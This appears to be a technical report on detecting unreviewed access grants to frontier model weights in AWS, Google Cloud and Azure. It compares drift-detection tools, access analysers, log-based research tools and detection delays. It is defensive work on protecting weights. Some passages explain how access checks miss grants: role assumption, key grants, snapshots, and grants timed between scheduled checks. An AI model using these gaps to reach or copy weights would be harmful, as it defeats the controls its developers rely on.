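| Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | No |

The reviewed code gives read access to a group and a service, so it follows the rule "no public buckets". The live bucket still follows the rule after the administrator adds a thirteenth named person. Cortex therefore reports no drift (the top row of the table), although the code and the bucket now have different readers.

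The third row means that if reviewers approved code that already breaks a rule against broad access, an administrator can broaden the live access further without creating drift under that rule. Cortex may list the original fault as an ordinary misconfiguration, but it would not show the added access as a separate difference.

Cortex calculates drift only if a rule about code has a counterpart for live resources and Cortex can match the block of code to one particular resource. In variant (b), the administrator created the policy by hand, so Cortex has no block of code to compare it with.

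Palo Alto Networks mentions modified access policies among the manual changes that can weaken security unnoticed. Cortex can report a modified policy when it breaks one of these paired rules, for instance by opening the bucket to everyone. Cortex would need a pair of rules containing the approved names to report one extra named reader.

The company says the design separates real security risks from normal operational variation. For most resources this is a reasonable tradeoff, because it avoids false alarms like those from CloudFormation's exact comparison. The weights bucket is unusual because one additional reader can do lasting damage without breaking any general rule.

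Palo Alto Networks also sells Prisma Cloud, which compares live settings with the infrastructure template itself, according to the company's *Drift Detection*. If the template declares the bucket's policy, an added reader should count as drift even if the grant breaks no security rule. Prisma Cloud covers only resources that a company deployed with Terraform or CloudFormation, so, like Terraform, it has difficulty with a new policy that no template describes. A buyer who sees "drift detection" in a feature list therefore needs to ask what the product compares live settings with.

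### A rule for the thirteenth reader

AWS lets customers write their own rules, either in a policy language called Guard or as a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. A Lambda function suits this purpose because it can query several resources and fetch a file from elsewhere. In words, the rule would be: "Every person or program that can read the weights must be on the approved list." The function would work like this:

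1. Fetch the approved list from the latest reviewed version of the policy files. It contains twelve named people and the training service. If the list is missing or unreadable, report a failure.
2. Read the bucket's policy and write down every identity it allows to read the files. If the policy contains a wildcard, or anything the function cannot interpret, report a failure.
3. Go through the users, groups and roles in the account, and add each one whose own policies allow it to read the bucket.
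4. Replace each group with its members, and each role with the people and programs that can use it.
5. Remove everyone on the approved list. If anybody is left, report the bucket as non-compliant and name them.

In the notation of sets, with *L* for the live readers and *A* for the approved ones, the bucket passes only if

*L − A = ∅*

The opposite difference, *A − L*, contains approved people who currently have no access. It doesn't endanger the weights, but it shows that the files don't match the cloud.

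AWS's ready-made rule performs roughly steps 2 and 5. Step 3 lets the custom rule catch variant (b), because the new policy on the thirteenth person's account adds that person to *L*. Step 4 can catch variant (c), but only if the function can read the group's membership. If the group belongs to a company directory outside AWS, the function has to query that directory too. The custom rule can still miss variant (d), because the function checks only the buckets it knows about. To catch that variant, the developer would also have to keep a list of every place where the weights are stored and run the same check on each.

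Steps 3 and 4 are also harder than they look because several policies can combine to allow or block a request. Access analysers are designed to work out the result.

### What keeps the approved list honest

The ready-made AWS rule keeps its list in its own settings. An administrator who can edit those settings can give the thirteenth person access to the bucket and add them to the list, and the rule will still report the bucket as compliant. Kim and Spafford wanted Tripwire's baseline kept on read-only media for the same reason. For the custom rule, the nearest equivalent is to fetch the list from a repository where nobody can approve their own change. The function's code needs the same protection, since an administrator who can edit it could make it return "compliant" every time.

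Engineers can also weaken the list by writing broad entries. AWS's rule accepts partial matches, so one entry can cover every role in an account. This saves work when a team often creates new roles, but it also approves any role the administrator creates later. If the list names a group, whoever controls the group's membership can change who is approved without editing the list. Listing people individually takes more work to maintain, but reviewers can see exactly whom they are approving.

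If the list is kept separate from the Terraform files, every legitimate new reader requires two edits. When somebody forgets to update the list, the rule reports an approved colleague. Generating the Terraform permissions and the rule's list from one reviewed file avoids this.

The team can test the rule by giving a harmless test identity access to the bucket and checking that the result changes to non-compliant. Without such tests, the team could go months without noticing that a compliant result comes from a broken rule rather than a correctly configured bucket.

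### Google Cloud: asset feeds and posture drift

Google Cloud divides the work between two services. Cloud Asset Inventory, the one most like AWS Config's recorder, keeps information about an organisation's resources and policies. An engineer can create a feed that sends a message whenever chosen assets change, as Google Cloud's *Monitor asset changes with Pub/Sub* explains. The feed can cover a project, a folder or the whole organisation, and it can report changes to allow policies. Its messages can contain both the current and previous state, so a program that receives them can identify a new reader.

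A feed reports changes to a program but doesn't evaluate them. The engineer can add a condition so that only some changes produce a message. Google Cloud's *Monitoring asset changes with conditions* has an example that sends a message when a bucket's allow policy includes `allUsers`, Google's name for anyone on the internet. This condition is another "no public buckets" rule, so the thirteenth reader would produce no message. For an approved-list check, the feed should report every change to the relevant allow policies, and the receiving program should compare the members with the reviewed list.

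The feed's scope determines which grants the program can find. A feed for the bucket alone covers variant (a), but it misses a role granted on the project that contains the bucket, because that grant changes the project's allow policy rather than the bucket's. A feed for the whole organisation's allow policies can cover both, but it misses variant (c), the new group member, because no allow policy changes. A feed reports only changes, so the company also needs one full comparison at the start to find any improper reader that already has access.

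The other service is Security Command Center, Google's posture scanner. One of its features reports "posture drift", but the term has a narrow meaning here. A posture is a set of policies that a company deploys to its organisation, a folder or a project. Google Cloud's *Security posture overview* lists two kinds of policy that a posture can contain: organisation policy constraints, which restrict how people may configure resources, and detectors, which check for insecure settings. Companies can write their own versions of either.

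Google Cloud's *Manage a security posture* defines drift as a change to one of these policies outside the posture, such as an administrator editing a constraint in the console. The service then creates a finding, its term for a reported problem. Granting the thirteenth person access changes the bucket's allow policy but not the constraints or detectors, so this drift in permissions does not count as posture drift.

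One of the detectors could report the grant separately if its condition covered such a case. Google's example custom detectors check whether a company replaces its encryption keys often enough and whether datasets are encrypted with the customer's own keys. Its ready-made postures for AI workloads also contain general policies, including one that restricts public internet addresses for notebooks, the interactive environments where researchers run code. None of these examples involves a list of approved readers.

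Posture drift detection can still help when the administrator has to weaken a constraint before making the grant, because the change to the constraint would produce a finding even if the grant did not. Google recommends keeping the posture file under version control, which gives reviewers a trusted version to compare against. Google also offers a way to create the file from the policies already in force, but that file would carry over any constraint that somebody has already weakened.

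The feature requires the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center. Google plans to shut down the Enterprise tier on 21 May 2027 and move its customers to Premium, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes*.

### Azure: checking the route of a grant

Azure Policy is Microsoft's counterpart to AWS Config rules. It evaluates resources against definitions that Microsoft or the customer wrote, so the result again depends on whether a definition contains a general prohibition or the customer's own list.

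Azure can also alert administrators when somebody assigns a role outside Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a Microsoft service through which companies grant powerful roles, often for a limited time and after approval. Microsoft's *Configure security alerts for Azure roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes this alert. Because it checks how the person received the role, it doesn't need a list of approved people, and it works even if the new access breaks no general rule. For the corresponding alert on company directory roles, Microsoft advises administrators to find out where the outside assignments come from and prevent further ones.

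If the developer grants all access to the weights through PIM, this alert tests almost directly for an out-of-band grant. The level at which the administrator assigns the role also matters, so the developer should test the alert with one role assigned on the storage account that holds the weights and another on the whole subscription (Azure's unit for grouping and billing resources).

The alert works less well with infrastructure as code, because access can be approved through either PIM or the code repository, and the alert covers only PIM. If reviewers approve a new reader in the Terraform files and Terraform assigns the role directly, the alert may fire because the assignment was made outside PIM. If the administrator uses PIM to give the thirteenth person access that no reviewer of the files has seen, the alert does not fire.

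## Can a tool work out who can really read the weights?

The set of people who can read the weights can change even while the live permissions match the reviewed policy exactly, because the policy may name a group, role or program that several people can use. To find everyone with access, a tool has to follow every route from a person to the weights, including routes through systems that the policy files don't describe.

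### Routes that a policy comparison misses

In variant (c), adding the thirteenth person to the approved directory group leaves the bucket's policy unchanged. Something similar can happen on AWS if employees sign in with their directory accounts. Directory group membership then determines which AWS role an employee can use, and the role's permission policies don't list those employees. A group may also contain other groups, so someone can be added to a nested group that the reviewers never looked at.

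Copies of the weights (variant (d)) have their own permissions. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) gives an example from outside AI. In 2022 a government website leaked confidential gun permit data because its access rules covered a Tableau workbook, a kind of interactive report, but not the sheets inside it. An AI developer's copies may include backups, earlier versions from training, and disk snapshots (stored images of a server's disk). A disk snapshot on AWS has no policy to compare. Customers share it through a separate setting, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*.

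Access can also change through the encryption key, because anyone reading encrypted weights needs permission to use the key too. That permission can come from the key's policy or from a grant, which is a separate record attached to the key. If an employee can already read the bucket for routine work but can't use the key, a new grant would let them read the weights without any change to the bucket and key policies that reviewers approved.

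Someone using one role may also be able to assume another, which means acting with its permissions. Each AWS role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. If the administrator adds the thirteenth person to the trust policy of the training service's role, that person can read the weights as the training service, even though the role's permission to read the bucket hasn't changed.

Finally, a server that has loaded the weights holds a copy in memory, which the bucket's rules don't protect. Anyone with administrative control of the server can extract that copy. The developer may run the model on many such servers, maintained by engineers who may never have needed access to the bucket.

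A defender who wants to cover these routes needs an inventory of current access and a history of changes for each:

| Route | Record of who has access now | Record of changes or use |
|---|---|---|
| Directory group | Membership list, with nested groups expanded | The directory's own audit log |
| Copy, backup or snapshot | List of every copy, with its permissions and sharing settings | Audit log of snapshots created or shared; log of files read or copied |
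| Encryption key | Key policy and list of grants | Audit log of changes to either |
| Role that others can assume | Trust policies, and policies that let an identity assume roles | Audit log of changes to them, and of each time somebody assumes the role |
| Server with weights in memory | List of such servers and of everyone who can control them | Login and command logs |

On AWS, the log of files read or copied may be incomplete, because CloudTrail does not record reads of individual files in a bucket unless the customer switches this on.

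### Effective access as a path through a graph

One graph can represent all of these routes if effective access means reachability. Its nodes are people, groups, programs, roles and resources. An arrow from a person to a role means the person can act as that role, and an arrow from a role to a bucket means the role can read the bucket. An arrow exists only if the request would pass all the provider's checks, so a deny rule removes the arrow for any request it blocks.

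Let *reach(p)* be the set of identities that person or program *p* can act as, including *p* itself. Let *B* be the identities that may read the bucket, and *K* those that may use its key. The effective readers are then

*R = { p : reach(p) ∩ B ∩ K ≠ ∅ }*

To read the weights, a single identity has to be in both *B* and *K*, because AWS checks both permissions against whoever makes the request. Someone who can assume two roles, one that can read the bucket and another that can use the key, cannot combine their permissions.

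Consider a small company where the reviewed policy approves a readers group and the training service:

- Ana belongs to the readers group, whose members can use the role `weights-reader`.
- The training service runs under the role `trainer`.
- Ben maintains the release system and can use the role `deployer`, which can assume `trainer`.
- Cleo checks storage costs and can use the role `storage-audit`.
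- `weights-reader`, `trainer` and `storage-audit` may read the bucket, but only `weights-reader` and `trainer` may use the key.

It is easiest to work backwards from the weights:

1. *B* contains `weights-reader`, `trainer` and `storage-audit`.
2. *K* contains `weights-reader` and `trainer`, so these are the two roles in *B ∩ K*.
3. The readers group leads to `weights-reader`. The training service and `deployer` lead to `trainer`.
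4. Ana is behind the readers group, and Ben is behind `deployer`. Nobody else leads to either role.

The effective readers are Ana, the training service and Ben. Subtracting the approved list leaves Ben, who can read the weights even though no policy on the bucket mentions him or `deployer`. If the administrator now gives `storage-audit` a grant on the key, that role joins *K* and Cleo becomes a reader.

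The tool has to repeat the calculation starting from each copy of the weights. A server that holds a copy becomes another point in the graph, with arrows from everyone who can control it. The tool can overlook a reader if a record is missing. For instance, without access to the trust policy of `trainer`, it has no arrow from `deployer` and won't find Ben.

The graph also leaves out access that somebody could create. An administrator who can edit trust policies may have no path to the weights today but could add one in a minute. Counting such people as current readers would put most cloud administrators on the list, so a defender can keep a separate list for them.

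### What AWS's access analysers report

AWS sells this kind of calculation as IAM (identity and access management) Access Analyzer. Its external analyser looks for access from outside a "zone of trust", which is either one account or the whole organisation. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the analyser treats sharing inside the zone as safe and does not report it. The thirteenth reader is an employee whose identity is in the developer's own account, and therefore inside the zone, so the external analyser would not report that person's access. The analyser covers 15 types of resource, including snapshots, keys and roles, so it would report a disk snapshot that the administrator shared with a private AWS account.

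The analyser can detect access that nobody has used. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, a technology called Zelkova translates policies into logical statements and gives them to solvers, programs that work out whether a set of statements can all be true. The solvers can establish whether the policy would allow some request from outside the zone. Zelkova then runs narrower checks to find out what kind of access the policy permits. In the rare cases where the analysis is inconclusive, the analyser reports the access anyway, because AWS would rather raise a false alarm than miss real access.

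The internal analyser, which AWS introduced in June 2025, is better suited to finding the thirteenth reader. The customer chooses the resources, and the analyser reports each user or role in the account or organisation that can reach them. It combines the resource's policy with identity-based policies, organisation-wide limits and permissions boundaries, so it can find variant (b), the new policy on the thirteenth person's user account, even if nobody has declared that policy in Terraform.

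It reports approved readers as well, so a company still has to compare the findings with its reviewed list. A program can fetch the findings through AWS's API and do the subtraction. This would replace much of the difficult policy reading in a custom AWS Config rule, but several limits remain:

- The findings name AWS users and roles. If the administrator adds somebody to a directory group that leads to an approved role, the role is the same as before and the analyser has no new principal to report.
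- AWS describes access paths as combinations of identity and resource policies. It doesn't say that the analyser follows one role into another, so a finding for `trainer` may not lead the defender to Ben. The company should test this with its own roles.
- Internal analysis covers six types of resource: two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of AWS's DynamoDB database. It doesn't analyse keys, role trust policies or disk snapshots for access by colleagues.
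- It works on whole buckets. If one bucket holds several models, a customer can't ask for an analysis of one model's files.
- The customer needs an analyser in each region that holds copies. An analyser set up for all buckets in an account also picks up new ones, according to AWS, whereas one set up from a list of named buckets misses a new copy.

The calculation can also fail because it is too large or because the analyser lacks permission. An organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles gets no internal findings at all. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*, a resource open to more than 3,000 principals produces an error instead of a list. The analyser also reports an error when it isn't allowed to examine a resource, which happens with the external analyser, for example, if a key's policy admits only one administrator role. A security team that filters out these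 errors could overlook a key whose readers nobody has checked.

Access Analyzer can also check whether an updated policy grants new access compared with the existing version. An engineer could treat the reviewed bucket policy as the existing version and the live one as the update. This would compare what the two policies permit instead of their wording, but it would still miss access granted outside the bucket policy.

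### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's nearest counterpart is Policy Analyzer. It can list the principals that have permission to read a bucket, including through roles inherited from the project, folder or organisation. It can also replace groups with their members if it can read the membership, so it suits variant (c), the new group member, better than AWS's internal analyser does. The results can also include people who can impersonate a service account, Google's identity for a program.

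Policy Analyzer checks allow policies but not deny policies, so it may list people whom a deny policy blocks. It also leaves out access control lists, an older system that can grant access to a bucket or a single file. This omission is more serious for the weights. A company can close the gap by turning on uniform bucket-level access, the Google Cloud setting that disables these lists for a bucket.

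Azure's portal can show the roles a person holds on a storage account, including those inherited or granted through a group. But a storage account also has access keys, and anyone with a key can read the data without holding a role. They can also use the key to create a signed link that works for anyone who has the link. The list of role assignments therefore doesn't cover everyone who can read the data unless the developer has disabled access by key. A tool should also count anyone whose role lets them retrieve the keys.

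### Learning the rules from access logs

An access analyser has to read every policy that affects a decision. In older or more mixed systems, those policies may be spread across a web server, an application and a database, each with its own format. P-DIFF, the program presented in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), instead infers the rules from access logs, which record who asked for what and whether the system allowed it.

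P-DIFF represents the rules as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about each request, such as whether the file is in a certain folder. An ordinary decision tree treats a mixture of allowed and refused requests as uncertainty. In P-DIFF, each endpoint of the tree stores its results in time order, so the program can tell whether they are mixed because the rule changed.

To decide whether a group of requests needs one rule or two, P-DIFF counts how often the result changes. With 0 for refused and 1 for allowed, and *y₁, …, yₙ* as the results in order, the change count is

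*CC = Σ |yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ|*

Suppose the log shows requests for file 1 and file 2, both refused, and then requests for the same files, both allowed. With 0 for refused and 1 for allowed, the results are 0, 0, 1, 1, which is one change. Separate rules for the two files would have one change each, or two in total, so P-DIFF keeps one rule and infers that somebody opened the whole folder. If the log instead shows file 1 refused and then allowed, followed by file 2 refused and then allowed, the results are 0, 1, 0, 1. That is three changes under one rule but two under separate rules, so P-DIFF makes a rule for each file.

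When a new request has a result that the tree doesn't predict, P-DIFF treats this as a change of policy. By default it alerts administrators only when the system allows something that it previously refused. Xiang and colleagues trained P-DIFF on the first 70% of the period covered by each of five logs and tested it on the rest:

| Source of the log | Period covered | Policy changes in the test | Found | False alarms |
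|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2 weeks | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Research centre's website | 11 months | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| University course website | 11 months | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Company firewall | 3 hours | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| Research group's website | 1 month | 17 | 17 | 0 |

In total, P-DIFF found 93 of 99 changes, with 12 false alarms. Only the Wikipedia changes were real. The other four organisations had kept no history of their rules, so the researchers generated random changes and replaced the logged results with ones that fitted them. The results show that P-DIFF can recover rules from realistic patterns of requests, but only the Wikipedia part tests how well it handles the changes that administrators make.

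The weights bucket would be a hard case for P-DIFF. Xiang and colleagues found that it mostly missed changes to things people rarely accessed, and few people access a frontier model's weights. The log may also contain no refusals for P-DIFF to learn from. If only approved readers have ever tried to open the bucket, every result is "allowed" and the change count is already zero. P-DIFF then has no basis for creating separate rules for different people, and Cleo's first successful read could look normal. It would still prompt an administrator to check her access if her name had never appeared in the log.

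P-DIFF may be more useful after a theft. It can search backwards from a suspicious access for the change that allowed it, and it identified the right change for 283 of 303 test accesses. The search relies on logs that Xiang and colleagues assume nobody has disabled or altered.

### Grants that nobody has used

An access log records only requests for data, so the first entry showing someone's new access to the weights may be the theft. If an administrator grants a person access on Monday and that person copies the weights on Friday, the log won't show the new access until Friday. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists this among P-DIFF's limitations, because the rules P-DIFF infers can't change until an access contradicts them.

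The audit log should record the administrator's grant on Monday, and the live permissions include it from then on. A defender therefore needs to check the permissions themselves as well as their use.

AWS also has an analyser for unused access, which reports permissions that a role hasn't used for a number of days the customer chooses. It could eventually flag a dormant grant, but AWS describes its findings by service and action, not by individual bucket. If the thirteenth person's role reads files from other buckets every day, it already uses the action needed to read the weights, so the analyser may not report that permission as unused. The analyser also works from the policies attached to roles, so it isn't designed to find a grant in the bucket's own policy.

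### Comparing readers with existing groups

*Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, 2010) describes a system from Microsoft Research India designed for companies that have no written access policy. The system checks permissions before anyone uses them. It compares the people who can open a folder with the company's existing groups, such as departments or mailing lists, and reports anyone who doesn't fit.

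For the weights, Baaz would start with the thirteen people who can read the bucket. It would then look for a group, or a combination of groups, that covers as many of them as possible without adding too many others. If the research team's mailing list contains the twelve approved readers, one person is left over. Baaz reports leftover people when they make up less than half of the readers, so it would report the thirteenth. It gives each report a priority of one minus the leftover fraction, which here is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92.

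A second method, for companies without suitable groups, compares folders with each other. If the same twelve people can open a hundred folders and a thirteenth can open only a few of them, Baaz suggests the thirteenth may not need that access.

Das and colleagues ran Baaz on three sets of permissions and asked administrators and owners to judge the results. The comparison with groups produced these reports of possible excess access:

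| Permissions checked | Groups used for comparison | Reports | Correct | Unusual but intended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server with confidential data | Mailing lists | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal web pages | Mailing lists | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Membership of mailing lists | Managers' teams | 18 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The strongest result comes from the file server. Baaz's ten correct reports there concerned seven people with unwarranted access to 1,639 folders. Das and colleagues also checked what Baaz had missed. They spent two days asking the owners of 276 folders who should have access, and found four more cases of excess access. Baaz had found ten of the fourteen known cases. It missed two because it couldn't read the membership of a private mailing list, the same kind of gap that can hide variant (c). It also missed two in which the people with excess access made up more than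 half of a very small set of readers.

If the administrator gave twelve extra people access to the weights at once, they would be half of the readers, and because of that threshold Baaz would report none of them. An administrator could also add the thirteenth person to the mailing list, and then everyone would fit the group. Das and colleagues designed Baaz to find mistakes, on the assumption that nobody has tampered with its inputs.

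A developer with a reviewed list of readers can compare names exactly, so has little need for Baaz's guess about who belongs. The method could be more useful for forgotten copies of the weights in buckets that no reviewed policy covers, where an odd mixture of readers may be the best available sign that somebody should investigate.

### Later work

Researchers have continued to study logs, though often for other purposes. In *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations*, Bauer, Liang and colleagues (2012) look for forbidden accesses that resemble permitted ones, which helps administrators find people with too little access. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) groups similar log entries to create new rules, mainly for organisations moving to a different access system. AWS offers a simpler commercial version that generates a policy from the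 actions a user or role has taken in a chosen period.

If the thirteenth reader has already opened the weights, a policy generated from past use may include that access, just as files generated from the live permissions would.

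## How fast would an unreviewed grant surface?

A tool that responds to each change can report an unreviewed grant within minutes, while a tool that runs once a day may take up to a day. Either can be too slow to protect model weights, because someone with a fast connection can copy a terabyte within 15 minutes of gaining access.

### The parts of the delay

Detection delay is the time from a grant taking effect to a responsible person learning of it. Up to five things have to happen in that time:

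1. The provider delivers a record of the administrator's change to a place where a program can read it. This is log delivery.
2. The tool reaches its next comparison. A tool that runs on a schedule can spend most of the delay here.
3. The tool evaluates the permissions, which means working out whether they differ from the reviewed policy or break a rule.
4. A notification service passes the result to an email address, a chat channel or a pager.
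5. Someone reads the notice and takes responsibility for it. This is acknowledgement.

The total is their sum:

*detection delay = delivery + wait + evaluation + notification + acknowledgement*

Some of these terms can be close to zero. A program that runs whenever a new log file arrives has almost no wait. Terraform does not have to wait for log delivery, because it reads live settings straight from the provider.

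Vendors publish figures for some of the first four terms. Acknowledgement depends on the company's own staff, and it can take longer than all the other steps combined. If a notice arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday in a mailbox that nobody opens until 9 a.m. on Monday, acknowledgement alone takes 63 hours.

### Documented times

In the table below, a typical value is what customers can usually expect, a default is what they get unless they change a setting, and a schedule is how often the vendor runs the tool.

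| Tool | Documented time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config, continuous recording | Usually right after it detects a change; notice within minutes | Typical, best effort |
| AWS Config, daily recording | At most one record per resource every 24 hours | Customer's setting, best effort |
| AWS Config, periodic rules | Every 24 hours | Default |
| CloudTrail log files | About 5 minutes on average | Typical, expressly not guaranteed |
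| Access Analyzer, external access | About 30 minutes; up to 24 hours if it misses the change | Typical |
| Access Analyzer, internal access | Every 24 hours | Schedule |
| HCP Terraform drift detection | "Periodically"; 24 hours in an example | Example only |
| Argo CD, change in the cluster | Comparison on each change to a managed object | Default, no time stated |
| Argo CD, change in the repository | 2 to 3 minutes | Default |
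| Flux | 10 minutes in an example; minimum 60 seconds | Customer's setting, no default |
| Azure Policy, after a change | About 15 minutes | Typical |
| Azure Policy, full evaluation | Starts every 24 hours; no stated finishing time | Schedule |
| Google Cloud asset feeds | "Real-time", but allow-policy data can lag by about 36 hours | No delivery time stated |

None of these figures is a guarantee. By contrast, Prisma Cloud's *Asset Inventory* gives a service level agreement for Palo Alto Networks' posture scanner, promising customers that it will refresh the inventory of cloud resources within 24 hours. The agreement doesn't cover the time to raise an alert or to reach a person.

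### AWS Config

AWS's *Recording Frequency* says continuous recording "can provide immediate detection" of unauthorised changes. Elsewhere, AWS says that AWS Config usually records a change right after detecting it, but on a "best effort" basis, and that recording can sometimes take longer. A company that needs a firm upper limit should plan around the "best effort" description.

The delay also depends on how the company receives the data. AWS Config sends change notices within minutes, but it writes its history files to a storage bucket only every six hours. If the security team's program reads those files instead of the notices, the team might not learn of the thirteenth reader until six hours after AWS Config recorded the change.

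AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a wait of up to 12 hours for changes to default network resources that AWS Config can't infer from related resources. This special case doesn't involve permissions, but it gives an idea of how long AWS Config's periodic re-examination can take when it receives no direct signal of a change.

A customer's question on AWS's forum, *AWS Config Resource Update Latency?*, describes a different problem. After the customer updated a bucket's policy and reran a rule they had written to check it, AWS Config still gave the rule's code the previous policy. The question has no answers, so there may be another explanation, and one report doesn't show how common such delays are. But if AWS Config does pass on old settings, a rule could run promptly after the administrator's grant and still return "compliant".

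Periodic rules add their own delay. AWS Config runs them every 24 hours unless the customer chooses 1, 3, 6 or 12 hours, and the schedule for delivering snapshots, which are full copies of AWS Config's current records, can override that choice. In an example from AWS's *ConfigSnapshotDeliveryProperties*, a customer sets a rule to run every six hours but has snapshots delivered every 24 hours, so AWS Config runs the rule only every 24 hours. An engineer who looked only at the rule would expect a maximum wait of six hours instead of 24.

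### CloudTrail, as documented and as measured

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records administrative actions in files and typically delivers them to a storage bucket within an average of about five minutes of the API call, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. The *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* on AWS's Chinese site still list 15 minutes, the usual figure until AWS updated its main documentation in March 2023.

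Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay at Tracebit, a security company that monitors customers' AWS accounts. Each record in a CloudTrail file contains the time of the action, and the storage bucket keeps the time when CloudTrail wrote the file. Cox subtracted one from the other for a week of records from Tracebit's own accounts:

- The average delay was around two and a half minutes.
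- The 99th percentile was just over five minutes, so 99 records in 100 arrived within about that time.
- Fewer than 1 record in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes.
- The slowest took more than 16 hours.

Cox examined the records that had taken hours and found nothing about the events themselves to explain the delay.

The average delay also varied with how busy an account was. For one AWS service, it was 2 minutes 44 seconds in Tracebit's busiest region, while in a region with very little activity nearly every record took five minutes. Cox suggests that CloudTrail starts a file when the first event arrives, adds later events to it, and delivers it after five minutes, so later events have a shorter wait. A developer may have other good reasons to keep its weights in a separate, quiet account, but it can expect a delay closer to five minutes than two and a half.

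These measurements cover one company's accounts in one week of 2023, and only the first of the five parts. They support AWS's five-minute figure as a typical value but not as a maximum, since a few records arrived hours late and the record of an unreviewed grant could be just as late.

### Access Analyzer

The external analyser is the fastest of AWS's analysers to respond, but it is the wrong one for detecting a grant to an employee. AWS says it examines a new or changed policy within about 30 minutes. In rare cases the analyser isn't notified of the change, for example because of a problem with CloudTrail's log delivery, and finds it in the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. A change to a multi-region access point, which is a single address for buckets in several regions, can take up to six hours.

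Only the internal analyser would report the thirteenth reader, and AWS doesn't give a 30-minute figure for it. After an initial scan that may take hours, it rescans all policies every 24 hours. If the administrator makes the grant just after a scan, the analyser won't examine it until the next day. The findings may then take more time to appear in the dashboard.

### HCP Terraform

An older edition of HashiCorp's *Health* said the company's hosted drift detection ran about every 24 hours, and a later edition said about every 4. The current edition says only that assessments are periodic, and gives 24 hours as an example. Customers can see when the next assessment is planned on the Drift page of each workspace, a set of resources that Terraform manages together.

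The service counts the interval from the most recent assessment or apply. If the interval is 24 hours and engineers applied a change four hours ago, the workspace's next assessment is due in 20 hours. If an engineer starts a run during an assessment, the service cancels the assessment and tries again in the next period. HashiCorp warns that frequent runs may prevent assessments altogether. Skipped assessments matter less in that case, because an ordinary run makes its own comparison and an engineer who reads the plan can see the added reader.

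If the latest run ended in an error, or somebody cancelled or discarded it, HCP Terraform pauses assessments until a run succeeds. A workspace that stays in this state for two weeks gets no drift detection during that time, whatever interval the company chose.

### Argo CD and Flux

According to Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization*, Argo CD reacts to changes in the cluster as they happen, so the often-quoted three-minute figure applies only to changes in the repository. Argo CD checks the repository every 120 seconds, plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so it should detect within about three minutes that reviewers have removed somebody from the files.

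Flux's *Kustomization* requires users to set an interval and gives no default. Its example uses ten minutes, and the minimum is 60 seconds. Engineers may prefer a long interval because every comparison uses computing power. In *increase spec.interval of FluxCD resources*, a contributor to the open-source Sylva project calls the project's 15-minute default "probably much too aggressive" and proposes correcting drift less often. That may suit ordinary software settings, but it lengthens the time that an improper grant of permissions can last.

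The delay in detecting an unreviewed grant on the storage bucket depends on how often a second controller, such as Crossplane or Config Connector, polls the cloud provider.

### Azure Policy and Google Cloud

Azure Policy has a result about 15 minutes after a resource changes, according to Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources*. Azure sends notice of a changed result only after the evaluation finishes, and the notice can take up to 20 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Reacting to Azure Policy state change events*. If both delays occur in full, a program receives notice of the grant after about 35 minutes.

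The 15 minutes apply only to the resource that changed, because Azure Policy doesn't evaluate other resources in response. If the administrator grants a role on the whole subscription, a rule that checks the storage account may not run until the next full evaluation. Full evaluations start every 24 hours, and Microsoft gives no expected finishing time because a large set of rules and resources can take a long time to evaluate.

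Google Cloud's figures are the hardest to reconcile. The company offers asset feeds as a source of "real-time notifications". According to its *Asset types*, almost all resource updates are available within minutes, but data about allow policies can lag by approximately 36 hours and some identity data by up to seven days. Google doesn't give separate delays for feeds, searches and exports.

The company should plan for 36 hours until it has tested its own feed, because the thirteenth reader's grant is a change to an allow policy. A feed may well deliver most policy changes quickly. Google warns that the inventory can, in rare cases, miss an update entirely. A scheduled program that reads the live allow policies directly from the provider, as often as engineers choose, would be a useful second check.

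### The arithmetic of scheduled checks

Suppose a tool compares the permissions every *T* hours and the administrator makes the grant at a random moment. The next check is then equally likely to be any time away, from zero up to *T*, so

*mean wait = T/2*

*longest wait = T*

For a daily check, the mean is 12 hours and the longest wait is 24.

The administrator may also remove the grant before the next check. Let the grant last for *L* hours, where *L* is shorter than *T*. A check can see the grant only if the administrator made it during the *L* hours before the check. That is *L* hours out of every *T*, so

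*chance that a check sees the grant = L/T*

A grant that lasts one hour has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of appearing in a daily check. If a grant lasts at least as long as the interval between checks, at least one check will run while it is active. The next table applies the formulas to an 800-second grant (13 minutes 20 seconds).

| Interval between checks | Mean wait | Longest wait | Chance of seeing an 800-second grant |
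|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 22% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.7% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.9% |

The formulas assume that every check works and takes no time, and that the grant comes at a random moment. The last assumption fits an engineer's mistake better than an insider's deliberate grant. Someone who knows the schedule can make the grant just after one check and remove it before the next, so neither check detects it. HCP Terraform's Drift page, for instance, shows anyone with access when the next assessment is due. Engineers can remove this advantage by running extra checks at unpredictable times.

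### Short grants and event records

AWS Config's daily recording has the same weakness as a daily check. AWS's *RecordingMode* explains that it stores a resource's most recent state over the last 24 hours, and only if that state differs from the previous record. If the administrator adds the thirteenth reader at 10 a.m. and removes that reader at 11, the state at the end of the day matches the state at the start. AWS Config then stores nothing, so an investigator who later checks the bucket's history will see no sign of the grant.

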